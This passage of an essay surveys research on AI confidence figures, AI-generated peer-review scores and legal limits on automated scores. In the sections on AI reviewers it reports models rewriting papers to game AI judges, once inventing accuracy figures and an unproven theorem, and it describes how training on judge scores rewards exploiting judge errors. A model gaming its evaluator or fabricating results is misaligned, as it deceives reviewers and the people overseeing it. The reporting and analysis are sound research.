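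Eikema and colleagues call an expression of confidence faithful when it matches the model's own consistency, whether or not the answer is correct. A model that consistently gave the same wrong answer would be faithful if it sounded certain, and their trained model got only about 22% of the main questions right. Trainers need to know the right answers to tie confidence to correctness. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a method that rewards a model when its stated probability matches how often its repeated attempts at a question are right. It also cites findings that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, can make calibration worse.

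### What "likely" means to a model

Even when a model chooses its words faithfully, readers may understand them differently, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did with "serious possibility". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions of probability and compared their answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". But they put "possible" at about 51% on average, against 37% for people, who are split between readings near zero and near 50%. Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do, so a reader may find a model's "unlikely" more reassuring than it should be.

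Petridis and colleagues gave the models the words without any claim attached. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at how models use such words in their own answers. They gathered human ratings of 115 expressions and used the ratings to turn the hedges in answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into numbers. In seven of eight tests, the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics, they did worse than chance, meaning that the model tended to use more certain wording in its wrong answers.

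Duan and colleagues then set the human meanings aside and gave each expression a value based on how often a model's answers were right when it used that expression. These values did about as well as methods that sample several answers to every question. In effect, they made a version of Kent's table for each model, and anyone who wants a model's "likely" to have a definite meaning would need such a table.

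### What people do with the figure

A displayed confidence figure changes readers' opinions less than its size might suggest. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's reply about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some people saw a correct reply and others a wrong one. Some screenshots expressed high or low confidence with a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a change of wording, while others added only sources or nothing to the reply.

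On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence replies at 3.77 and low-confidence replies at 3.62. They trusted the chatbot slightly less, by 0.13 standard deviations, when it showed a percentage than when it showed a label. Once they learned whether the reply was correct, the type of display no longer affected their trust, though trust fell most after a wrong answer shown with high confidence.

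The experiment therefore does not support the idea that a percentage has more authority than the same confidence expressed in words. However, it measured ratings of trust, not how much people changed their own opinions. People also saw 30% about as often as 85%, whereas a chatbot with the habits Dai and Wang describe would show them 90%, 95% or 100% almost every time.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, most of whom preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. The interviewees disagreed about what the percentages meant. Some took 85% as the chance that the reply was right, others as the share of the reply that was accurate or came from its source. Several switched between these readings in one conversation. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, which would leave no reason to check it again.

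Showing where the uncertainty lies sounds like a better idea than giving one figure for a whole reply. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tried this with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot was wrong on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw a score for the whole reply, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words:

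| Display | Agreed with the chatbot | Clicked a link to check | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the reply | 65.7% | No clear change | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Shading on each word | 73.0% | No clear change | 64.8% |

Shading the words made people agree with the chatbot more often, and scoring the steps made them check less. All the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Scoring the whole reply or each step made people less confident in their own answers but didn't help them find the chatbot's mistakes.

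The displays differed in design and in how they estimated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of these results. The scores may also have made the displays less useful. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the chatbot's typical overconfidence, and no display can direct people to an error scored as nearly certain. But the people who saw scores for each step checked less, though they had been given no better reason to believe the answer.

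### When the figure carries information

A confidence figure is informative about correctness if a model's answers are right more often when the figure is higher. Even a figure that is far too high can be informative, as with the mathematical problems that ChatGPT chose, and someone with a record of past answers can then correct it. In the worked table, reading 95% as 80% and 80% as 70% would remove the calibration error if new questions resemble the old ones. The order of the answers would not change, so the AUROC would stay at 0.59, and 12 of the 25 wrong answers would still be in the group with the highest figure.

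A confidence figure adds little to the answer itself if the model gives nearly every answer the same figure, or if answers with high figures are no more likely to be right than the rest. A user who sees a single "95% confident" can't tell whether either is true. Without a record of the model's accuracy on similar questions, the safest reading is that the model has given its answer and would give it again.

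Confidence figures for essay marks are harder to check because there may be no correct mark. A school could define one, such as the average mark from five experienced markers, and count the model as right when its mark is within a point of it. A stated confidence of 90% would then be a prediction about the markers' average, which the school could test. Without such a definition, a confidence figure only makes the model's mark look better supported.

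## What happens when people and models aim at the score

Suppose a school finds that a model's marks on last year's essays agree closely with those of five experienced markers. That is good evidence about last year's essays, which students wrote without knowing that a model would mark them. This year's students may ask the same model to score their drafts and keep whatever changes raise the mark. If some of those changes don't improve the essay, the marks will become less accurate, even though neither the model nor the rubric has changed. People often call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It is a reason not to rely on validation alone, because a validation study covers work people produced before they had reason to aim at the score.

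### Law-school rankings

In *Engines of Anxiety*, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder documented how the U.S. News & World Report rankings changed American law schools. Nguyen (2024) summarizes their findings in *Value Capture*. Before the rankings, law schools had different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or help for disadvantaged communities nearby. The ranking formula left out most of these aims and gave the most weight to new students' grades and LSAT scores and to how many graduates found jobs. A school that kept an unusual mission usually fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants. Most schools eventually reorganized their admissions and teaching around the formula.

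A law school that trains its students well should place more of them in jobs, so the share of graduates with jobs is a reasonable sign of quality. But a school can also raise that share by counting jobs that have nothing to do with law. GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), an article about the book, reports that U.S. News and the American Bar Association tightened the rules so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counts the same as one at a law firm. Sauder, interviewed for the article, called the process "a continual game" in which people find a way around each improvement. A better formula may therefore restore the measure's accuracy only for a while.

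Rankings can also become self-fulfilling. If a school drops a few places by chance, strong applicants may go elsewhere, and the weaker class then lowers the school's next ranking. Anyone who later checked the original ranking against student quality would find it more accurate than when it first appeared.

### Value capture

Law-school administrators may have disliked the rankings and pursued a higher rank only because money depended on it. Nguyen regards that as an ordinary case of bad incentives, but thinks the rankings changed what many applicants wanted. Choosing a school used to make people work out what they wanted from a legal career. When Espeland and Sauder read online discussions among later applicants, they found that most just wanted to get into the "best" school, meaning the one with the highest rank.

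This is an example of value capture, in which a person has rich or still-forming aims, their surroundings offer a simplified version, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without any adjustment. A person can instead use a number as a guide. Someone who wants to work on immigration reform can consider school rankings, because a prestigious degree brings influence, and still pick a lower-ranked school that teaches activism. Someone who counts steps for their health can ask after a few months whether they feel better, and stop counting if they don't.

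More subtly, people describe their aims as they always did but use a number to decide whether they have met them. A student might sincerely say that the point of an essay is to argue well, yet stop revising as soon as the model's score reaches 8. Nguyen's 2026 book *The Score* begins with a personal example. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, Nguyen came to treat rising in philosophy's rankings as success without being told to, and nearly left the profession after ten years of increasingly boring work.

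Value capture is hard to tell apart from a response to incentives. Employers also care about law-school rankings, so an applicant who follows them may just want a job. People who discuss applications online may also care more about rank than others do. Nguyen's best counterexample, taken from Merry, is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The United Nations published it with a long report on its limitations, but governments largely ignored the report and competed for rank. No concrete reward depended on rank, though governments may still have wanted the prestige.

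When a school uses a model's scores only for practice, its students gain nothing by gaming them, but they could still come to write for the scores.

### How well AI reviewers agree with people

Peer review shows how large the effect can be when a language model is the judge. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) studied papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where reviewers score each paper on a scale up to 10. Detection software classified 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference as entirely AI-generated. The researchers had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers.

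The AI scores had a correlation of 0.15 with the scores of individual human reviewers. The human reviewers of those papers had a correlation of 0.14 with one another, so an AI's score predicted a person's about as well as another person's did. The two AIs had a much higher correlation with each other, 0.49, but their agreement doesn't make them more accurate, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

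*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found far better agreement with people. Three models' scores for 64 papers from the 2024 and 2025 conferences had correlations of 0.58 to 0.61 with the human scores. Both studies tested Sonnet 4.5, and its correlation was 0.12 in the first and 0.61 in the second, so the choice of models can't be the main reason for the difference.

One reason is that Yang and colleagues compared the models with the average of each paper's human scores, which is less noisy than a single score. The size of this effect follows from a standard formula:

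correlation with the average = correlation with one reviewer × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

Here k is the number of reviewers and r is the correlation between them. With four reviewers, about the usual number at ICLR, and an r of 0.14, averaging would raise Sonnet's correlation from 0.12 to only about 0.20. If people had agreed that little in the second study, even a judge that scored every paper at its true quality would have reached a correlation of only about 0.63.

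The human scores in the second study were probably more consistent. Baumann and colleagues used scores from before the reviewers discussed the papers, while the older data may contain scores revised during discussion, which often brings reviewers closer together. The mix of papers also matters, since Yang and colleagues found weaker agreement in samples with more middling papers. The models may also have seen the older papers and their public reviews in training. Each study used about 60 papers, so both results are rough, and the 0.6 in particular may not hold for new papers.

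Baumann and colleagues also checked which scores better predicted whether the conference accepted a paper. Among 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, the AUROC was 0.82 for the average human score and 0.71 for the average score from AI-generated reviews. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 0.80 and 0.75. The organizers had these scores when they decided, so the comparison partly measures which reviews influenced them.

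### Raising scores without better research

To see how easily authors could raise their papers' AI review scores, Baumann and colleagues gave a model the text of each paper and its AI review, and told it to rewrite the paper for a higher score. Nobody corrected the rewritten papers. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the 10-point scale, and rewriting cost about 25 cents per paper.

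Most, but not all, of the changes were cosmetic. The researchers inspected five papers that had gained at least a point. In one, the model had added an experiment with invented accuracy figures, and in another, a theorem that the original did not prove. The 0.45 therefore reflects more than style, though fabricated results don't improve the research either.

Yang and colleagues set stricter limits. Their system could change how a paper presented its work, but not its methods, experiments, figures, equations or numbers. It read the AI's reviews, chose ways to answer the complaints, revised the paper and had the AI review it three more times. It kept a revision only if the reviews improved. After at most eight rounds, the average gain was 1.21 points, and 75% of papers gained at least one point. On a smaller set of papers, they compared this system with simpler methods:

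| Method | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Eight rounds, abstract only | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Eight rounds, whole paper, fixed set of changes | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Up to eight rounds, changes chosen from the reviews | 1.53 | 1.02 |

Repeated attempts on the whole paper raised scores far more than a single rewrite did. Chance variation in scoring explains little of this, because a model's three reviews of the same paper typically differed by less than 0.3 points. Papers that the system had revised to score well with one model also gained 0.88 points on average when a different model reviewed them.

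One paper's score rose from 3 (rejection) to 6 (weak acceptance). The AI reviewer had criticized it for testing its method on only two datasets. The revision described the two datasets as "complementary data regimes", and the next review listed this as a strength and criticized the small number of datasets more mildly.

The revisions sometimes changed the scientific content. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which. By the researchers' threshold, only 20 pairs had the same scientific content, and the conclusions and main claims had changed most. Part of the gain therefore probably came from claiming more from the same evidence.

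Other results suggest that the effect is less reliable than these averages imply. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite 120 ICLR papers in opposite directions on six features of style, then had five models review them. Emphasizing favorable comparisons in the results raised scores by 0.29 points on average, and playing them down lowered scores by 0.30. Improving all six features at once helped considerably when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting but hardly at all when GPT-5.5 did. Low AI scores tended to rise after a rewrite, while high ones tended to fall. The papers in Yang and colleagues' main experiment started with average scores between 3.8 and 5.1, so stronger papers might gain less.

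### Training a model on rubric scores

A developer can build the same kind of search into a model's training. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores each one against a rubric, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This procedure can't distinguish a better answer from one the judge overrates.

The essay rubric gives a weight of 5 to a sound argument, 3 to good evidence and 2 to correct spelling, so an essay that lacks only the sound argument deserves 50%. If the judge mistakenly accepts the argument one time in five, the essay gets 60% on average. If the essay also claims to have answered the main objection, and the judge then accepts the argument three times in five, the average rises to 80%. If sound arguments are hard for the model to write, it will learn to make that claim long before it learns to write them.

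Good validation results do not rule this out. Suppose that a judge's scores for ordinary answers depend equally on true quality and on errors unrelated to quality, both following a bell curve. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71, higher than in many of the studies of essays and papers. But an answer that scores 10 points above average is only 5 points better on average, so half of the advantage that training rewards is error. If the model learns to exploit those errors until their standard deviation doubles, while the spread of true quality stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.45.

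Yang and colleagues measured the effect of such selection with a revision system they built, although it changed the papers and not the model that wrote them. With Sonnet 4 as the judge, the system raised the papers' average score from 3.80 to 5.27 without any new experiments.

Models can also have writing habits that AI judges overrate. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs to hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analyzed results, GPT-6-astra's versions had 1.30 qualifications unsupported by the source per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. When asked only to polish the text, the model added almost none. AI reviewers gave higher scores to rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, and the scores fell when the researchers removed only the qualifications. People in a small study found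 the same rewrites harder to read.

Two PhD students checked GPT-6-astra's work against the full papers and found that most of the claims it had withdrawn were overstated, but most of the qualifications it had added were redundant. The study did not examine how OpenAI trained the model, so it can't show that judge scores caused the model's caution. A developer who used such reviewers' scores as the reward would probably make that caution stronger.

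### Whether prose is any safer

A defender of scores can reply that people game written assessments too. The revisions in Yang and colleagues' experiment changed the reviews as well as the scores. A model that compared the reviews from before and after revision found more praise in 86% of rounds and milder criticism in 68%. The AI reviewers also repeated the papers' descriptions of themselves as if they were findings. A conference that dropped the scores but kept the AI's comments would still have misleading reviews.

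A number makes gaming easier, partly because it gives the writer a single target. In 18% of the rounds, the AI praised a paper more and also criticized it more harshly. An author who read such a review would have to decide whether the revision had helped, but an author with a score would only have to check whether it rose. In 16% of the rounds in which the score rose, the criticism also became harsher, which someone who looked only at the score would have missed.

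Numbers also make repeated testing easy, because a program can compare 5.2 with 5.4 after every revision without anyone having to read anything. Prose judgments are harder to compare this way, but another model can turn them into numbers. Yang and colleagues had a model rate the change in praise and criticism from −10 to +10, and their system used those ratings alongside the scores to decide which version to keep.

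Finally, a cutoff makes small gains valuable. If a conference accepted every paper with a score of at least 6, a gain of 0.45 wouldn't help a paper at 3 but would get a paper at 5.7 accepted. Authors just below the cutoff would have the most reason to game the score, and their papers are also where a small error changes the decision. A verdict of "accept" or "reject" divides papers just as sharply, but an author who gets only comments can't see how far the paper is from acceptance or whether the last revision brought it closer.

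## The case for withholding or restricting scores

A conference that sends authors comments without a score makes its judge harder to game. Lawyers have an older reason for withholding numbers. People who see a number may neglect the evidence that isn't quantified. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe argued for this reason that trials should generally do without calculated probabilities of guilt, even when the arithmetic is correct.

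### One chance in 12 million

Tribe was responding partly to a robbery trial in California. In June 1964 a young blond woman robbed Juanita Brooks in an alley in Los Angeles. A neighbor saw a woman with a blond ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a mustache. A few days later the police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, a couple who seemed to fit the description.

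Brooks could not identify either defendant at the trial, so the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor. The prosecutor supplied a figure for how common each feature was: 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car, 1 in 4 for a man with a mustache, 1 in 10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 3 for a blond woman, 1 in 10 for a Black man with a beard and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Multiplied together, these figures give 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor asked the jury to treat this as the chance that the couple were innocent, and the jury convicted them.

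In *People v. Collins* (1968), the California Supreme Court reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction for four reasons that Tribe sets out. Nobody had given any evidence for the six figures. Multiplying them was wrong anyway, because many men with beards also have mustaches. The robbers might not have had all six features, since a witness could be mistaken. And even a correct 1 in 12 million would only be the chance that a random couple fits the description. Among 24 million couples, about two would fit, so a couple who fit would have roughly an even chance of being innocent. Time's *Decisions* quotes the court as saying that the jurors were "unduly impressed by the mystique of the mathematical demonstration".

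Tribe had clerked at the court and drafted much of the opinion, so his article is not independent support for it. But the court was ruling on a bad calculation, and Tribe also objects to careful ones.

Two other writers, Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley, had proposed that jurors combine statistics with the rest of the evidence by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability. In their example, someone has killed a woman with a knife, and the knife has a palm print like the defendant's, of a kind that one person in a thousand has. A juror who put the chance that the defendant was the killer at 25% before hearing about the print should now put it at:

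0.25 / (0.25 + 0.001 × 0.75) = 0.997

Tribe points out what the formula leaves out. A killer might wear gloves or wipe the knife, and the real killer might have planted the defendant's knife. If each of these has a probability of 10%, the result is very different:

(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.101 × 0.75) = 0.75

No evidence at such a trial would show whether 10% was right, so the jury would hear 0.997 and have to discount it by an amount nobody could give them. Tribe calls this the "dwarfing of soft variables" and thinks putting numbers on only some of the evidence may cause more mistakes than using no numbers at all. Finkelstein, a legal scholar, and Fairley, who taught statistics, made the mistake despite their training. The figure also covers only who used the knife. Murder requires intent too, but Tribe expects jurors' eyes to return to the "imposing number on the board".

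The quantification fixation that Chang and colleagues found 50 years later is a similar effect.

Tribe's remedy depends on who would see the numbers. His article suggests, for example, that the judge could consider the statistics and use them to decide which side must produce more evidence, without showing them to the jury. In a footnote, he also allows that a professional body with enough skill and time might learn to handle them.

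The case for withholding model scores starts from the extra weight that a number can gain just by appearing next to words. Warnings reduce such effects without removing them, as the criminal sentences chosen by lawyers who had rolled loaded dice suggest. An institution that can't show that a score deserves its influence should therefore leave it out rather than rely on a printed caution. Careless readers may be at fault for misusing a score, but Tribe's article argues that if allowing a technique makes its misuse likely, the harm from that misuse counts against allowing it.

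### Jurors who underweight statistics

In *Human Information Processing and Adjudication* (1980), the psychologists Michael Saks and Robert Kidd considered Tribe's critique perhaps the most thorough of its kind, but they disputed his picture of jurors. Drawing on research on judgment, they argued that people are more likely to neglect statistics than to be overwhelmed by them.

Experiments with mock jurors mostly support Saks and Kidd. In 1988 David Faigman and A. J. Baglioni had 180 adult-education students read about a trial in which the culprit's blood type matched the defendant's. When the students learned how rare the blood type was, they raised their estimates of guilt by less than Bayes' theorem requires. In 1992 Gary Wells tested a case much like one that Tribe discusses, in which a bus has caused harm and one company owns 80% of the buses in the area. Most people agreed there was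 about an 80% chance that the bus belonged to that company, but few would hold the company liable. Many more would hold it liable if a witness who was right 80% of the time said the bus was the company's.

These results count against the idea that a number overwhelms all other considerations. But Bayes' theorem is a fair standard only if the calculation includes everything that matters. A juror in the palm-print case who goes from 25% to 85% has given the print too little weight if the correct figure is 99.7%, but too much if it is Tribe's 75%. Some jurors who seemed to underrate blood tests may have been allowing for errors and frame-ups that the experimenters left out. Wells's participants may also have thought it unfair to hold a company liable just for its size, whatever the odds.

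These experiments also didn't give other jurors the same evidence in words, so they can't show whether the numbers had more influence than prose would have. They do weaken the general case for withholding scores, because they give no reason to think that people usually give a number too much weight. There is still a narrower case for withholding a score that nobody has shown to be accurate. Such a score may deserve almost no weight, so even mild deference to it could be too much.

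### AI reviews without ratings

The largest trial of withholding scores took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference in 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labeled AI review, for less than a dollar per paper. Each AI review listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation. At least two people also reviewed every paper in the first round, and people made all the decisions.

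AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* explains that the rule was meant to keep the AI review factual and leave subjective judgments to the human reviewers. The organizers did not mention any finding that reviewers defer to numbers.

Authors, reviewers and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, about 2,000 of them on AI reviews and the rest on human ones. Of those who answered about AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. Biswas and colleagues compared the two kinds of review on nine criteria, and the AI reviews did better on six, including finding technical errors and raising points that readers had not considered. They did worse on the other three, dwelling more on minor issues, making more technical errors and giving more unhelpful suggestions. People chose whether to answer, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

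None of this tests the ban on scores, because every paper got the same kind of AI review and there were no scored AI reviews for comparison. The human reviews did come with ratings, but they differed from the AI reviews in many other ways. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Supporters of withholding scores would hope for a low figure, but people may not notice what influences them, and the figure might have been just as low with scores attached.

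It might also be too low. Nearly half of the same group (46.6%) said the AI review had found concerns that a person would have had difficulty catching. If those concerns were serious, more people should have changed their minds. The written comments suggest one reason they did not. Respondents complained most often that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance badly, and many also complained of nitpicking. A long list of faults with no overall verdict leaves readers to work out which ones matter. A score would have shown how much the model thought the faults mattered, though that judgment might have been wrong, given how weakly AI scores matched those of individual reviewers in Baumann and colleagues' study.

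The organizers could easily have settled the question by adding scores to a random half of the AI reviews and checking whether the human scores for those papers moved toward the AI scores.

### Turnitin's asterisk

Turnitin, whose software many schools use to check students' work, hides some low scores in its AI-writing report. The report gives the percentage of a paper's text that Turnitin's detector classifies as AI-written, but for scores above 0% and below 20%, it shows an asterisk instead of the number and highlights no passages. According to Turnitin's guide to the report, false positives are more common below 20%, and hiding these scores makes misinterpretation less likely.

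Turnitin at first displayed the low percentages with an asterisk warning that they were less reliable. Its later rule follows the argument for withholding quite closely, since the company removed the number where it had evidence of more errors instead of relying on the warning.

The asterisk still shows that the detector found something, and a suspicious teacher may ask what it was. The cutoff also makes a small difference look large, because a paper at 19% gets no number, while a paper at 20% gets one that a teacher can quote in a misconduct hearing. The remaining percentages are easy to misread. A score of 40% can be taken as a 40% chance that the student cheated, when it means that the detector attributes two-fifths of the text to AI.

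### Risk scores and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a few years treated a risk score as a reason to regulate the software that produced it. Under a 2016 law, software that supports medical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
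- It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets those professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

In September 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software giving a risk score or probability for a specific disease did not meet the third condition for exemption from device rules. The agency worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and thought the danger was greater when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options. Makers could still sell such software, but they had to follow the device rules, which for many products means showing the FDA evidence before selling them.

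In January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance that dropped its earlier statement about risk scores, so a product no longer loses its exemption merely because it produces a score. Because the law has not changed, software that reads scans or heart tracings is still a device, and so is software that gives doctors a recommendation they cannot examine for themselves.

That last condition could still matter for language models. A doctor can check a formula that adds points for age, smoking and blood pressure. A model may list reasons for its risk score, but Preiss and Yang found that a model's reasons tend to change when someone suggests a different score, so those reasons may not be the basis for the number. The exemption also covers only software for professionals, so it would not cover a grade for a consumer like Fowler's F. Topol reportedly thinks such a chatbot should not give such a grade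 at all. However, the FDA's separate policy on general wellness products may leave some consumer software unregulated.

### When a credit score is the decision

European law can restrict a score without hiding it, by attaching duties to whoever produces it. In the leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to pay their debts. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

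Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. The regulation also entitles people affected by such a decision to meaningful information about the logic behind it. The German court that referred the case reasoned that if only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

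In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. The legal duties that come with a score therefore depend on how heavily lenders rely on it, whether or not it is accurate, and a score that everyone ignores brings few duties.

This left applicants to prove how much a bank had relied on a score, and German courts disagreed about what they had to show. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth presumed that a business that pays for scores relies heavily on them, unless someone proves otherwise. In *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), the appeal court OLG Bamberg held that creating or sending a score was not enough if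 a third party then made its own decision. Janal complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (2026) that most German civil courts had carried on as before.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four SCHUFA cases on October 21, 2026. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and a court in Dresden must rehear the cases. But Rijo (2026) writes in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the court's reasons help consumers. If a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It can't refuse just by calling the method a business secret.

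The lawsuits also became easier to win. According to *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary on the rulings, a new rule of proof means courts will presume that a score caused a refusal if the refusal comes immediately after SCHUFA sends the score. Hubrig objects that people get the fuller explanation only after they have lost the loan or the apartment. SCHUFA has been moving to a new score with 12 published criteria, and a new German provision on scoring took effect on November 20.

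The reasoning in the European ruling on credit could also apply to a model that scores job applicants. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human involvement as an example of an automated decision. An employer who reads only the applications that a model scored highest would have trouble arguing that the model made no decisions.

### The suit against Eightfold

Two job applicants in the United States, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to apply a 1970 credit law to hiring scores. They say that Eightfold, whose software rates how well applicants fit a job from 0 to 5, scored their applications and that employers then rejected them. They argue in their complaint that such a score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If it is, an employer that intends to reject someone because of the score must first notify the applicant and provide a copy of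 the report, according to *Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Unlawfully Collects Job Applicants’ Data*. The act also lets people dispute errors in such reports.

Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that the case for calling a tool's output a consumer report gets stronger as the tool moves from organizing facts, such as job titles and dates, to making inferences about a person. Eightfold's scores reportedly cover "hireability" and fit with a company's culture. On this view, an employer could not escape the law by replacing a score of 2 with "poor fit", because the inference matters more than the number. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software also allegedly labels people with phrases such as "team player" and "introvert", which would raise the same question of whether the output is a consumer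 report.

*AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* suggests that Eightfold could defend itself by arguing that it is not a consumer reporting agency, or that an exemption for information about its own dealings with a person applies. According to AI CERTs, the applicants filed the suit in a California state court on January 20, 2026, and Eightfold moved it to federal court on March 2. On October 1, Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still described the suit as a test of whether the act covers AI scoring tools.

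Neither legal route requires anyone to show that a score predicts who will be a good employee before using it. An applicant who receives a copy of their score of 2 out of 5 can correct a wrong job title but may be unable to show that the score is wrong.

### What withholding would cost

A school that replaces a model's 6 out of 10 with "promising but uneven" still passes on the model's opinion, but in a form that is harder to check. The school can avoid much of this problem by recording the scores without showing them to teachers and later comparing them with the teachers' own marks. Tribe similarly suggested that the judge should see statistics that the jury does not. In the meantime, teachers mark without the model's help, so this approach does not benefit students whose teachers are less accurate than the model.

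Hiding a score from the person it describes is harder to defend than hiding it from the person making the decision. An admissions officer or hiring manager may defer too much to an untested score, which is a reason to withhold it from them. An applicant already harmed by a score needs to see it to challenge it. SCHUFA's clients saw its scores, but the people who lost loans could not find out how the company had calculated them.

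Readers can also turn words back into numbers. Without a score, one teacher may read "promising but uneven" as a 5 and another as a 7. Such guesses are rough, as Thaler and colleagues found even when senders wanted to inform receivers accurately. An author who wants a single figure can paste an AI review into a chatbot and ask for one, much as Yang and colleagues had a model rate the change in praise from one review to the next. That number would be based on the review rather than directly on the paper.

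Restrictions work best when an institution controls what its readers see. AAAI could leave scores out of its own AI reviews, but a reviewer could still upload the paper to a chatbot and ask for a score out of 10. Detection software found AI-generated reviews at ICLR's 2026 conference, which required reviewers to give a score, so some of them may already have done this.

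## The case for allowing scores that pass their own validation

A ban on scores would hide the good ones along with the bad. Claude gave the same mark as AlGhamdi to 99 of 100 multiple-choice answers, and students gain nothing if a teacher hides marks like those. The alternative is to show a score only for uses that evidence supports. Claude could then mark the multiple-choice questions while a person marks the drawings.

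### From output to decision

The usual way to organize that evidence comes from educational testing. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) treats validation as an argument. Anyone who wants to use a score first writes down every inference that leads from a person's work to a decision about that person, then tests the inferences that could be false. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to validating automated scoring.

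Suppose a college wants to send every student whose essay gets less than 50 from a model to a writing course. It would be relying on four inferences:

| Inference | What the college assumes | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The mark reflects the quality of this essay | Compare it with marks from people who have not seen it |
| Generalization | Another essay, request or prompt would give a similar mark | Vary all three and measure how much the marks change |
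| Extrapolation | Students with low marks also write poorly in their other courses | Compare the marks with later coursework |
| Decision | Students below 50 do better if they take the course | Send a random half of them and compare the two groups |

The last inference, that the course helps students with low marks, is easy to overlook. The marks could perfectly predict which students will struggle in later coursework even if the course didn't help them.

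In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that testing specialists use "validity" for two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for using it. The college needs both kinds of evidence, whatever it calls them. The distinction is useful because the company that sells the model could supply much of the evidence about what a score means, but only the college can find out whether its course works.

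A score can lead to a wrong conclusion even when the judge follows its prompt. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which three AI agents planned a trip together and one of them had been given the wrong destination. A judge flagged every statement that conflicted with the facts. When all the agents could read each other's messages, the share of facts that their outputs contradicted rose from 28.9% to 55.4%, as if the error were spreading. But an agent that pointed out its teammate's mistake had to mention the wrong city, and the judge counted that as a contradiction too.

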